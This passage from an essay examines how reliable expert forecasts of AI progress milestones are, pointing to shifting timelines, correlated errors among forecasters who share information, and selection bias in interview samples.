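The group's dates have moved almost as much. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but planners shouldn't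 treat a date as firm when it moves by years within months.

### How independent the experts are

Experts know things that measurements miss. The people Forethought interviewed knew about the queue for chips, and METR's players noticed how long it took to understand the agents' work. People can also judge a lab's strategy or the importance of an idea, for which there are no good tests. They are probably more reliable about these things than about dates and speedup multiples, because they get little practice at predicting those.

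Many of them also share information. Kokotajlo based his five-month doubling time partly on the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. Greenblatt co-wrote the workshop report, and Lifland gave feedback on Forethought's interviews. Steve Newman, who helped organise the workshop, also commented on a draft of Lambert's essay. Because of this sharing, several forecasts can contain the same mistake. If the errors of ten equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters.

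METR's assessment made this worse because so many people changed their forecasts in response to it. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the assessment changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Most of them had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so their new forecasts depend on METR's judgement and don't independently confirm it.

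The interviews also have a selection problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, but couldn't control who accepted. If half of all researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously and were twice as likely as the rest to accept an interview, they would make up two-thirds of the sample. Forethought found all five of its interviewees through professional networks, and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress.

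Forecasts are easier to learn from when people say in advance how new evidence would change their minds, as METR's pilot study asked them to. Forecasters could now record what they would conclude if a similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind found that the pace was 1.2 or 2.5 times the old one. If they wrote their answers separately, before seeing the result or each other's views, it would be much clearer how many of their opinions were independent.
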